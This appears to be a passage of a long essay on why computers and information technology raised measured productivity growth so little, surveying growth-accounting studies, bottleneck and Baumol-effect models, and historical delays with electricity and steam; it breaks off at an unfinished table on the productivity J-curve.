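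Labour productivity growth rose by about 1 percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. Using much the same method that had given such a small number in 1994, Oliner and Sichel now attributed about two-thirds of this rise to IT. The growing use of IT accounted for nearly half a point, and better methods of making computers and their chips accounted for another quarter of a point.

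Jorgenson and Stiroh also found that productivity growth sped up by about one percentage point. More capital per hour, much of it IT, added 0.49 points and faster TFP growth added 0.63, while slower improvement in workers' skills subtracted 0.12. TFP growth rose from 0.34% a year in 1973–95 to 0.99% in 1995–98. They traced much of this increase to the industries that made computers, chips and other high-technology equipment.

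Jorgenson and Stiroh found little sign of spillovers, and so little support for the popular idea of a "new economy" in which advances in computing would spread through every industry. Finance, insurance and real estate were among the heaviest users of IT, yet their productivity continued to grow slowly, perhaps partly because the output of a bank or an insurer is hard to measure. Jorgenson and Stiroh thought forecasters should expect somewhat faster growth for the next several years, provided that computer and chip makers kept up their rate of progress.

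These results depend on assumptions about how businesses use computers, and Oliner and Sichel found wide differences between their estimate and several others. Karl Whelan, a colleague at the Federal Reserve, put the contribution of computer hardware at more than 0.8 percentage points a year in the late 1990s, because he assumed that old computers remain fully productive until firms scrap them. Another colleague, Michael Kiley, assumed that installing computers seriously disrupts work, and calculated that their contribution had been negative since the 1970s. Oliner and Sichel considered Kiley's disruption costs too large, because his model implied that spending on training and upkeep would fall sharply once the investment boom ended, whereas established computer systems still need a lot of attention.

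If IT caused the revival, productivity growth should have risen most in the industries that invested most heavily in IT. Stiroh found this pattern in *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival*, including outside durable goods manufacturing, which suggests that the revival was not confined to the factories that made computers. This result is compatible with the earlier failure to find spillovers, because more equipment per worker raises labour productivity even if TFP stays flat.

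Over the full nine years, growth sped up by 1.5 points a year, and Byrne and colleagues attribute 0.73 points, or about half, to IT, compared with two-thirds in the earlier estimate for the first four years. Faster TFP growth in the rest of the economy accounts for the other half, but growth accounting can't identify its cause. Some of it may have been a spillover from IT, as businesses found better ways to use their new systems, and some may have had nothing to do with computers. IT therefore added between 0.7 points a year to the revival, if there were no spillovers, and 1.5 points, if all of the unexplained half was a spillover.

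### Gordon's dissent

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in 1999 that the revival was real only in the computer industry. After removing the temporary effect of the economic boom and the effect of changes in how the government measured prices, he calculated that the trend in productivity growth had risen by about 0.3 percentage points, all of which the computer industry could explain.

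Oliner and Sichel reproduced his arithmetic with newer data. Output per hour in computer manufacturing grew by 35.1% a year from late 1995 to 1999, and the industry made up 1.5% of business output, so it contributed 0.53 points a year to productivity growth. In the previous two decades, its productivity grew by 25.1% a year and its share of output was 0.9%, so it contributed 0.23 points a year, or 0.3 points less. If trend productivity growth in the whole business economy rose by only 0.3 points, then productivity growth in the other 98.5% of it did not improve at all, despite its huge purchases of computers.

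Oliner and Sichel agreed with Gordon about the computer makers, and their own estimate for the industry was 0.26 points. They disagreed with him about how much of the remaining speed-up would last. A revision of the national accounts in October 1999 then raised Gordon's estimate of the change in the trend to 0.5 points, which left 0.2 for the rest of the economy. Later data made the boom a less convincing explanation for the speed-up. Byrne and colleagues found that changes in how hard businesses worked their people and machines slightly reduced productivity growth over 1995–2004.

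Gordon's broader view, that computers would not bring lasting rapid growth, has held up better. By 2012 he was arguing that the IT revolution was mostly over and that its boost to productivity had lasted only about a decade. The title of his 2013 article in *International Productivity Monitor* describes a slowdown that "has returned after a temporary revival". He sees the IT boost as a single interruption in a long decline in productivity growth.

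### The slowdown after 2004

Later data support Gordon on the timing. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, report that US labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016. These figures differ slightly from those in the table above because they cover different years and a different part of the economy. Growth also slowed in 28 of the 29 other rich countries for which they had data, from an average of 2.3% a year to 1.1%.

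The 2008 financial crisis does not explain the timing of the slowdown, which had already begun. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out 2008 and 2009, the slowdown still appears in 28 of the 30 countries. They mainly blame delay, and cite several studies which found that mismeasurement was not the primary cause.

Byrne and colleagues asked whether the IT revolution was over. Their growth accounting supported Gordon's view, since IT's contribution had fallen from 1.50 percentage points a year to 0.64, slightly below its level before the revival. IT still accounted for about two-fifths of all productivity growth.

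They were more optimistic about the future because the technology was still improving quickly. Until 1993 the chip industry took about three years to shrink the smallest feature on a chip by 30%, which halves each component's area. From 1993 to 2012 it took about two years. The performance of Intel's processors rose roughly 30% a year between 2001 and 2012, which was slower than in the 1990s but still rapid.

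Official price statistics, however, showed the fall in processor prices slowing from about 50% a year to almost nothing by 2012. Byrne and colleagues suspected that the statistics were wrong. Intel had largely stopped cutting the list prices of older chips when better ones came out, so it was probably selling the old chips at discounts that the statistics missed. Using only each chip's price at its launch, they estimated that prices fell 36% a year from 2006 to 2011.

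Continued progress in chips makes the productivity record harder for optimists to explain. Computing power kept getting cheaper at a pace few other products have ever matched, yet its contribution to US growth fell by more than half. Some of the fall happened because factories moved abroad. The share of US business output that came from making computers, chips and communications equipment dropped by more than 70% after 2000, so productivity gains in those industries counted for less in the US figures. But the contribution from using IT also halved, which the movement of factories does not explain.

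Byrne and colleagues expected labour productivity growth to recover to about 1.8% a year, or to about 2.5% if faster progress in IT also encouraged innovation elsewhere. They stressed how uncertain this was, because almost all analysts had failed to foresee the major changes of previous decades. They noted that personal computers had taken more than a decade to show up in productivity, and that mobile devices and constant connectivity might follow the same pattern.

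A second wave had not arrived by 2016, when the data from Brynjolfsson and colleagues end. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office cut its ten-year forecast of US productivity growth from 1.8% a year to 1.5%. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey counted only one brief burst of US productivity growth since the 1970s.

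### Manufacturing without the computer makers

By the early 2000s many economists thought the Solow paradox was solved, because the gains from computers had finally appeared in the productivity statistics. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Return of the Solow Paradox?* with data on 387 US manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009.

For each industry they calculated the share of investment that went to computers, averaged over several years between 1977 and 2007. They then asked whether industries with a high share became more productive than the others. In simplified form, their equation for industry j in year t is:

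log(output per worker) = industry effect + year effect + β(t) × IT(j)

The industry effect accounts for some industries always producing more per worker, and the year effect removes changes that all industries share. IT(j) is the industry's computer share. β(t) starts at zero in 1980 and measures how much more output per worker had grown by year t in industries with a high computer share.

Across all manufacturing, an industry whose computer share was one standard deviation above average gained about 10% per decade in output per worker relative to an average industry. But when Acemoglu and colleagues removed the 28 industries that made computers and related electronics, most of the effect disappeared. Among the remaining 359 industries, those that invested heavily in computers gained an extra few per cent in the late 1990s. That advantage shrank after 2001 and was gone by 2009.

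Investment averaged over thirty years may have been a poor guide to which industries were using the latest technology, so the economists repeated the test with older and newer investment data. The most recent figures were the worst predictor of productivity growth in the 1990s, and none of the measures predicted faster growth in the 2000s.

The result was more favourable when technology use was measured with government surveys from 1988 and 1993, which asked factories in 120 industries whether they used any of 17 advanced technologies, such as robots and computer-controlled machine tools. During both the 1980s and the 1990s, output per worker grew faster in the industries that used more of these technologies. After 1999 it grew little faster there than in other industries.

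The economists then asked how output per worker had risen. If IT lowers an industry's costs, the industry should be able to cut prices and sell more. But from the 1990s on, total output in the industries that used more IT fell relative to other industries. Their output per worker rose because their employment shrank even faster. The economists considered two possible explanations for the fall in output, but neither accounts for it. Even if customers buy little more when prices fall, the quantity sold should not decline. Unmeasured improvements in quality would not explain why the industries' revenue in current dollars fell behind too.

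This is good evidence that, in manufacturing at least, the large productivity gains were in making computers. It supports part of Gordon's original argument and is consistent with Jorgenson and Stiroh, who found no evidence of spillovers. It is harder to reconcile with Stiroh's finding that the use of IT also mattered, although both studies show some advantage for heavy users in the late 1990s. Stiroh's data ended too early to show whether that advantage would last.

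But the study doesn't establish how much computers affected the economy as a whole. Most American workers are not in manufacturing, and the gains may have been larger elsewhere. The method also compares industries, so it would miss any benefit that reached all of them equally. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Their regressions describe what happened in industries with more IT, but something other than IT may have caused the decline in output and employment.

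### Growth over the whole period

Figures from Byrne and colleagues show no rise in the long-run growth rate of US labour productivity as computers spread. Productivity grew by an average of about 1.9% a year from 1974 to 2012, including the boom, compared with about 2.25% since 1889. Even in the late 1990s, as Jorgenson and Stiroh noted, growth had not returned to the rates of the 1960s.

In the same figures, IT supplied nearly half of all productivity growth both before and during the revival. Computers therefore contributed substantially after 1974, although productivity growth was, on the whole, lower than it had been before then.

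The revival seems to have raised the level of American productivity without permanently raising its growth rate. If productivity had kept growing at 1.56% a year after 1995, output per hour in 2004 would have been about 13% lower than it was. That gain lasted, but after 2004 productivity grew no faster than it had before the revival.

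## The bottleneck explanation of why cheap computing raised output so little

Computers added little to American growth before 1995 because they earned such a small share of national income, even though businesses were using hundreds of times more computing power. According to the bottleneck explanation, that share stayed small because an input's price collapses when it becomes abundant. The inputs that are still scarce then limit what the economy can produce.

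### Corn, computing and the Baumol effect

In 2018 a farmer in Illinois set a record by harvesting 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. Benjamin Jones uses this example to show that an amazing machine can matter little to the economy as a whole. Agriculture's share of GDP has fallen from about half to a couple of per cent, because farms became so productive that food got cheap, and people did not eat proportionally more of it. Doubling farm productivity would have freed a quarter of all resources for other uses when farming was half the economy, but would free only about 1% today.

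The economist William Baumol described the general pattern in 1967. Sectors whose productivity rises quickly tend to shrink as a share of GDP, while slower ones, including many services, take up more of it. This Baumol effect holds back overall growth because each sector's productivity growth is weighted by its share of spending. If computing makes up 4% of an economy and its productivity grows by 30% a year, while productivity everywhere else grows by 1%, overall productivity grows by about 2.2% a year. If computing keeps improving just as fast but shrinks to 2% of the economy, overall productivity growth drops to about 1.6%.

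Jones thinks something like this happened during the digital revolution. Calculations became almost free, but progress was much slower in generating electricity, getting across town, repairing windows, and treating broken bones. These things stayed expensive, so people spent a growing part of their income on them.

The Baumol effect, like the shift in the sandwich shop's budget towards bread, requires σ to be below 1.

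### Constant automation with constant growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built the Baumol effect into a model of automation. (The two Joneses are Benjamin and Charles.) They wanted to reconcile two centuries of automation with a growth rate that barely changed in the twentieth century. An older model, which Joseph Zeira published in 1998, predicts that growth should have risen:

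output = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

If machines do a share α of tasks and the general level of technology grows at rate g, output per person grows at g/(1 − α) in the long run, because higher output pays for more machines. With technology growing by 1% a year, raising α from a third to a half raises growth from 1.5% to 2%. Capital's share of income should rise as well, since it equals α. In the United States, both growth in output per person and capital's share stayed roughly stable for most of the century.

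Zeira's formula sets σ between tasks at exactly 1, and Aghion and colleagues lower it. Write β for the share of tasks that machines do, and divide the machines evenly among those tasks and the workers evenly among the rest:

output = A × [β × (K/β)^ρ + (1 − β) × (L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As before, ρ is (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below 1. Automating another task spreads the machines over more tasks and concentrates the workers on fewer. Investment can make up for the first effect by adding machines. The second raises output in the long run, because the human tasks limit total output and each now has more workers.

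Growth depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". If the economy automates 1% of the remaining human tasks every year and σ is ½, output per person eventually grows by 1% ÷ (1 − ½), or 2% a year. Once the economy is on this path, machines could go from doing 63% of all tasks to 87% over a century without any change in the growth rate. In the example that Aghion and colleagues work through, labour still earns around two-thirds of income even as it does a shrinking share of the tasks.

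So flat growth does not show that computers automated little, because an economy that automated a great deal at a steady pace would also have flat growth. But growth is steady in this model because it assumes that a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year. Aghion and colleagues describe how automation raises machines' share of income while falling prices lower it, and they concede that economists don't know enough about automation to predict which effect will be stronger. Benjamin Jones and Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, call a similar contest a "tug of war" and show that it can produce steady growth even if all technological progress consists of better machines.

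### What infinitely good software would add

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call bottlenecks "weak links". In Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory of economic development, the most fragile part of a complicated process determines how well the whole process works. According to Conversable Economist, the Challenger accident helped inspire the theory. The space shuttle exploded in 1986 because its O-rings, rubber seals between parts of a rocket, turned brittle in the cold.

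Jones and Tonetti apply the idea to a whole economy. With a finite list of tasks, their production function is:

Y = Z × (α₁Y₁^ρ + α₂Y₂^ρ + … + αₙYₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts of each task the economy completes, each α is a task's importance, and Z covers other influences on productivity. Machines can fully replace people in any task once they are good enough at it. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so no amount of one task can make up for the absence of another.

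To find the gain from perfecting some of the tasks, set Z to 1 and raise both sides to the power ρ. Y^ρ is then a sum with one term per task. In competitive markets, each task's share of this sum equals its share of income. If the tasks that are about to improve earn a share s of income, all the other tasks together contribute (1 − s) × Y^ρ. Now let the output of the improving tasks go to infinity. Because ρ is negative, their terms shrink to zero, and only the other tasks' contribution remains:

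Y_new^ρ = (1 − s) × Y^ρ

Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ and dividing by Y gives the gain:

Y_new / Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. If σ is ½, the exponent is 1, and unlimited perfect software would multiply GDP by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2%. Labour receives two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work that someone could do remotely on a computer, which makes s one-third. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in that work would raise GDP by only 19%.

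The table shows total output after the change, starting from 1:

| Share of the economy that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One-third (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The formula also limits what better computers could have added to output in the past. Computers' share of income in US private business peaked at 4.3% around 2000. Had they become infinitely powerful at the tasks they were already doing, output would have risen by about 4.5% with σ at ½, or 2% with σ at 0.3. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones observes that each of us has 100 million times more transistors on our desktop than people had in the 1970s, yet we are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still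 has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

The 19% figure assumes that the number of people doing the remaining tasks stays fixed, but everyone who used to do cognitive work would be free to help with them. That would double the workforce in the other human jobs. If the newcomers were as good as the people already there, output would rise by about 48%. Lawyers would need time to become good nurses or electricians, so the short-run gain would probably be closer to 19%. Even 48% is a one-time increase in output, and spread over twenty years, it would add about two percentage points a year to growth.

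Weak links can also make people more valuable when machines take over part of their work. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that we should stop training radiologists. Jones noted in a May 2026 talk that there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and that they earn more, because their job involves more than reading scans. Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

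### How strong is the evidence that σ is below 1?

These results depend heavily on σ. If it were 1, perfecting cognitive work would make output infinite.

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. They cite many studies of substitution between capital and labour, which almost always find values below 1. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues reviewed many of these studies and found an average of 0.3, while estimates in two recent papers are 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on σ between tasks, because firms also give machines new tasks when machines become cheaper, which makes machines look like better substitutes for people than they are when the division of work is fixed.

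This is good evidence about ordinary changes in prices and quantities, but much weaker evidence about free and unlimited cognitive work, because σ could change when conditions change that much. σ would rise if firms found new ways around their bottlenecks, and fall if they ran out of easy substitutions.

The income share of computers is more direct evidence. It rose from around 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although businesses have far more computing power than they had in 2000. Jones and Tonetti regard this as exactly what we should expect if σ is below 1, since the fall in the price of computing outweighed the growth in its quantity.

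The record from 1970 to 1990 fits the bottleneck explanation less well. In Oliner and Sichel's figures, the computing power that businesses used grew faster than its price fell, so computers became a larger part of all business equipment by value. If computers had been doing the same tasks throughout, this would suggest a σ above 1. The bottleneck explanation is consistent with these figures only if computers were also taking over new tasks from typists, bookkeepers and others, and this raised computers' income share faster than falling prices reduced it. That is plausible, but then we cannot infer σ from the income share without also knowing how quickly computers were taking on new work. The decline since 2000 supports a low σ only if computers kept taking on new tasks, or at least did not lose many of their old ones.

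Eden and Gaggl (2017) found that income moved from routine occupations, which information technology can replace fairly easily, to occupations that it complements. In their model, automation by information technology explains half of the fall in labour's share of income, yet they estimate the total welfare gain at only 4%. This fits the bottleneck account well, because even if machines can do a clerk's work very well, more clerical work is a poor substitute for everything else the economy needs.

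### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti also used their model to estimate how much of past TFP growth depended on automation. They studied US private business from 1950 to 2023, along with five individual industries.

They assume that a firm automates a task when a machine becomes just as cheap as a worker. At that moment the firm gains nothing, like Bob with his excavator in the trench-digging example. The gain comes afterwards, because excavators keep improving and people with shovels do not. This gives an equation for TFP growth:

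g(TFP) = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of productivity. The machines' lead is how many percentage points faster machines improve than people do each year.

To separate the two terms, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines had taken over human tasks. No statistical agency measures this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each sector, it listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do and that had existed throughout the period, such as assembling engines or fitting windscreens in car making. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task at ten-year intervals, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the estimates. Across private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining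 human tasks each year.

Statistics on output and wages imply that labour productivity, as the model defines it, grew by 2.3% a year. With σ at 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks accounts for 2.4% (1.7% ÷ 0.7), which leaves about −0.1% for the baseline. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, so machines must have contributed about 1.3 points. Since capital earned 35% of income on average, this implies a lead for the machines of 3.6 points a year.

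Jones and Tonetti then imagined that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while the machines they already used kept improving at the historical rate. Those machines would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero by 2023, when it was actually 42%. Because they would have earned so little of the economy's income, further improvements to them would have added almost nothing to growth, and the economy would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth.

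The bottleneck argument suggests that making computers faster at their existing tasks soon adds little to output, and that growth depends on finding new tasks for them. The fall in the price of computing could then be a poor guide to its economic effect, because the price can fall a thousandfold while computers take on new tasks only slowly.

The 87% figure depends heavily on σ, though. The estimated loss is 57% if σ is 0.1 and 134% if σ is 0.5. A loss above 100% means TFP would have fallen without further automation. With σ at 0.5, the baseline is −0.9% a year or lower, so people and everything else would have had to become less productive for 73 years. That is hard to believe, and suggests either that σ is lower or that ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation.

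The automation rates matter even more than σ. If the true rates were half of ChatGPT's estimates, the machines' lead in private business could be as low as 0.1 points instead of 3.6, and the baseline could explain nearly all TFP growth. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. That draft put the machines' lead at 5 points or more and the loss from freezing automation at essentially all TFP growth. Balsinde (2026), summarizing a talk they gave in February in *Past Automation and Future AI*, reports that automation accounted for "around half" of past growth. The 87% comes from the March version, which still carries a warning that the numbers may change. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the ChatGPT exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. Until they do, the calculation is more useful for showing how bottlenecks could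 have hidden the benefits of better machines than for measuring how much they did.

### Regulation, housing and slow adopters

Some things stay scarce for reasons that have little to do with what machines can do. Dourado argued in *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023) that computers and the internet had not removed the main obstacle in any of four large American industries. Land-use rules raise the cost of housing in big cities. Permits, public opposition and lawsuits delay power plants and transmission lines for years. Politics also holds back transport. The cost of a clinical trial has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, which Dourado blames mainly on dysfunction in the industry.

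Dourado expected AI to transform the media, where there are few bottlenecks, but the media make up perhaps 2% of world GDP. As a teenager in the late 1990s, he watched a jerky online clip of a surfer and concluded that internet video would never work. He was wrong about the technology, but thinks he would have been right to predict that it would not add much to economic growth.

The economist Tyler Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, combines this argument with the Baumol effect. Government and heavily subsidised sectors are slow to adopt new technology, and they make up more of the economy as other sectors become more productive. Even if AI came up with ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the pace of Food and Drug Administration approval would limit the number of new medicines. Cowen compares people who work with AI to the worst defender on a basketball team,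 whose opponent can keep taking open shots however good the other defenders are. He guesses that AI will raise annual growth by half a percentage point. He stresses that his view does not depend on pessimism about what AI models will be able to do.

Better technology may not remove these bottlenecks, but changes in the law could. Benjamin Jones expects people with something to lose to resist such changes, as airline owners and pilots might if a new form of transport threatened to make aircraft worthless. In reply, Davidson suggested that AI could do most of the work in a regulated profession while a qualified person gave legal approval. Places with looser rules would also prosper, giving others a reason to copy them.

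Regulation leaves much of the weak productivity record of computers unexplained. Manufacturers can generally change how they work more freely than hospitals or housebuilders. Yet Acemoglu and colleagues found that, outside the computer industry, the manufacturers that invested most heavily in computers had no productivity advantage left by 2009. Dourado also suggests that the productivity boom of 1995–2005 arguably came from the opening of China's economy rather than from digital technology, whereas Byrne and colleagues attribute about half of it to information technology. Regulation explains the small gains in large sectors such as housing more convincingly than the small gains elsewhere.

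### Dropping a bottleneck task

Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks, so an invention in their model is a new way to do an old task. Farmers have always tilled the soil, for example, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. But sometimes a new method makes a task unnecessary. A sandwich shop that runs short of bread can sell lettuce wraps. Dourado points out that a few pills can sometimes replace an operation, which removes the need for a robot surgeon.

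In the weak-link formula, dropping a task has the same effect as making it infinitely productive, because either way its term disappears from the sum. Removing a single bottleneck therefore raises output only modestly while many others remain. With σ at 0.3, removing the first third of the economy's constraints raises output by 19%, while going from 90% of constraints removed to 99% multiplies output by 2.7. If firms could use AI to redesign their work so that they needed fewer human tasks, the largest gains would come from eliminating the last few.

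The pill eliminates the task if we define it as "operate on the patient", but is only a new procedure if we define it as "treat the patient". If tasks are broad, σ between them may well be low, but there are many ways to automate each one. If they are narrow, each is harder to automate directly, but firms have more ways to do without it. An estimate of σ can therefore be combined with an estimate of the automation rate only if both use the same definition of a task. Jones and Tonetti take their σ from studies of capital and labour as a whole, and their automation rate from ChatGPT's lists of particular tasks.

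Reorganising work could also make the gains from automation arrive in jumps. In *Workflows and Automation*, Philip Trammell models jobs in which doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks has little or no effect, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more, since the firm can then hand the whole workflow to machines. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar result by looking at the order of steps in production. Automating a step helps most if AI can also do the steps next to it, so large gains arrive only when AI can carry out a long chain by itself. In both models, computers could automate scattered parts of people's jobs for decades and produce only small gains, and those gains would be weak evidence about the gains from automating whole jobs.

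Sceptics can reply that firms had fifty years to reorganise around computers, and many did, by closing typing pools and selling tickets online. Any gains from these changes are already in the growth record, and they were not enough to raise the long-run rate. Anyone who expects a different result from AI needs a reason to think it will remove bottlenecks faster than computers did.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that in practice firms have strong reasons to aim their research at bottlenecks, because improvements there earn the most. Firms had the same incentive in the computer era, but computers could not do much of the research themselves. Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers. Their numbers would grow with investment, directly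 relieving the shortage of human labour.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) goes further and argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer among the weak links. The author expects general-purpose robots to match a typical person at physical work by around 2030. People might still do some tasks, such as playing professional sport or caring for people with dementia, but the author doubts that economic growth depends on them.

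*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) sets out Pascual Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck, which helps to judge this claim. A task is a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the economy does ever more of the task or each additional unit of it becomes ever more valuable. So a task that cannot be automated is not necessarily a bottleneck. Factories, for example, could presumably keep expanding without professional footballers. But GDP measures what people pay for. If people with plenty of manufactured goods spent most of their extra income on human care, the Baumol effect would hold down measured growth however many factories robots built.

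Growth can still become explosive with a low σ if machines eventually take over every essential task. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's work with a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's simulations also end in explosive growth if machines can do everything, but the last human tasks delay it for decades.

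## The explanation from delay and mismeasurement

If the bottleneck explanation is right, the productivity statistics are roughly accurate, and computers added little because other things held output back. Two other explanations attribute larger gains to computers. The gains may come late, because firms need decades to reorganise around a new technology, or they may already be here but missing from the statistics. Both explanations could be true, but late gains should eventually raise measured growth, whereas statisticians could go on missing the others indefinitely.

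### Electric motors in steam-age factories

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David suggested that economists puzzled by computers should look at the history of the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. Edison opened his first central power stations in 1881. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David 2000) reports that electric motors still supplied less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the 1880s. Their share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and it did not pass half until around 1919.

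*The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes David's original article on how electrification would have looked in 1900. Only about 3% of homes had electric light, and people were as far in time from Edison's first lamps as David's readers were from the first microprocessor. An observer could easily have decided that electricity was a disappointment.

Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because their owners had designed them around steam or water power. One large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. At first, owners simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. Later, many installed several motors, each turning a shorter shaft for a group of machines. The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor.

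David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that unit drive let companies build light, single-storey factories, which no longer had to support heavy shafts. Managers could place machines in the order the work passed through them, instead of wherever a shaft ran, and could alter one department without stopping the whole plant. These changes mattered more than the energy saved, as Devine (1983) also found in *From Shafts to Wires*. But a company with a serviceable old factory had little reason to scrap it, and few architects and engineers knew how to design the new kind.

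TFP in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so the cause was clearly something that affected nearly all of manufacturing.

The surge had other possible causes besides electricity. Mass immigration from Europe stopped with the First World War, and new laws then kept it low. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer, and a favourable investment climate helped them build new plants. David and Wright think the surge came from the combination of these changes with electricity. The forty-year delay therefore depended partly on events unrelated to electricity, which makes it a poor guide to how long another technology should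 take.

Jack Triplett objected to the comparison because computers had become cheaper much faster than electricity had. David replied that the difference was smaller than it looked. On one estimate, the price of computer services, including software, fell by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993. The price of electric power fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, but by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. In any case, David thought the pace depended mainly on how hard it was to change everything else in the factory or office. This seems right, and it means nobody can infer the length of the delay from the price of the technology.

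### Steam took even longer

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In 1830 steam still supplied no more power to the British economy than water did, and steam engines made up about 1.5% of the capital stock. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting to estimate how much steam engines and railways together added to the growth of British labour productivity:

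| Period | Contribution of steam, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

Steam, the technology people associate with the Industrial Revolution, thus added almost nothing to measured growth during it. Early engines burned too much coal to compete with water power in most places. For the same work, a typical engine before Watt needed about 30 pounds of coal, Watt's needed 12.5, and a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century needed 5. High pressure required better boilers, and textile mills did not have an economical one until the 1840s. So steam's delay of about 80 years was largely due to the time it took to improve the engine itself, whereas much of electricity's delay came from the need for better factories.

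Crafts compared these figures with Oliner and Sichel's estimates for the United States. Information technology contributed 0.68 points a year from 1974 to 1990, the period that gave rise to the Solow paradox. Steam contributed much less even in its best two decades. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality more fully than historians can adjust the price of steam power, but Crafts roughly estimates that this accounts for less than 0.2 points. He suggests that computers raised productivity rather quickly by historical standards, and that the real puzzle is why people expected so much of them.

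His estimates leave out spillovers, such as the growth of industrial cities around steam-powered factories, and he thinks these may have been considerable after 1850. Even so, steam counts against the idea that a long delay is a sign of a huge gain, because the delay was very long and the measured gain was less than half a percentage point a year.

### How optimists and statisticians can both be right

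Brynjolfsson and colleagues used delay to explain the productivity slowdown after 2004. They considered three other ways to reconcile impressive technology with weak productivity growth. The technology might be overrated, the statistics might be wrong, or a few firms might be capturing the gains while their rivals waste resources trying to take them away. Two of the most profitable early uses of AI were targeting online advertisements and trading shares, where one firm's gain is often another's loss. They judged delay the most convincing explanation because it does not require either the engineers or the statisticians to be mistaken. Investors can value a technology for its future benefits before those benefits appear in productivity statistics.

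In their account, delay arises because a country needs time to build up enough of the new equipment to matter, and firms need time to discover and pay for the changes that make it useful. A company that installs software to plan its whole operation usually spends several times as much on training and redesigning its work as on the software and hardware. In an earlier study of large firms, Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that the productivity benefits of computers were small after one year and peaked after about seven. Online shopping took longer. It made up 0.2% of American retail sales in 1999, at the height of the excitement about it, and was only approaching 10% two decades later. Warehouse stores and supercentres changed retailing more in those years.

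Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether slow growth in one decade predicts slow growth in the next, and found that it hardly does in US data since 1948. When labour productivity grew 1 point faster than average over ten years, it grew less than 0.1 points faster than average over the following ten, and the earlier decade explained under 1% of the variation in the later one. A recent slump is therefore a poor guide to the next decade. But the data contain only about six separate decades, all with ordinary growth rates. They show that growth can rise from 1% to 3%, but provide no evidence on whether it can rise from 3% to 30%.

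### The productivity J-curve

If delay were the only factor, productivity would stay flat for a while and then rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that measured productivity may dip first, because firms pay for reorganisation years before it brings in any money and statisticians do not count the reorganisation as output.

A hypothetical firm employs 1,000 people and sells $100 million of services a year. Its staff, machines and prices stay the same. It moves 100 people from serving customers to redesigning how it works, which costs it $10 million a year in lost sales. Each dollar's worth of redesign then brings in an extra 20 cents every year.

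| Year | People redesigning work | Redesign already finished, $m | Sales, $m | Measured TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
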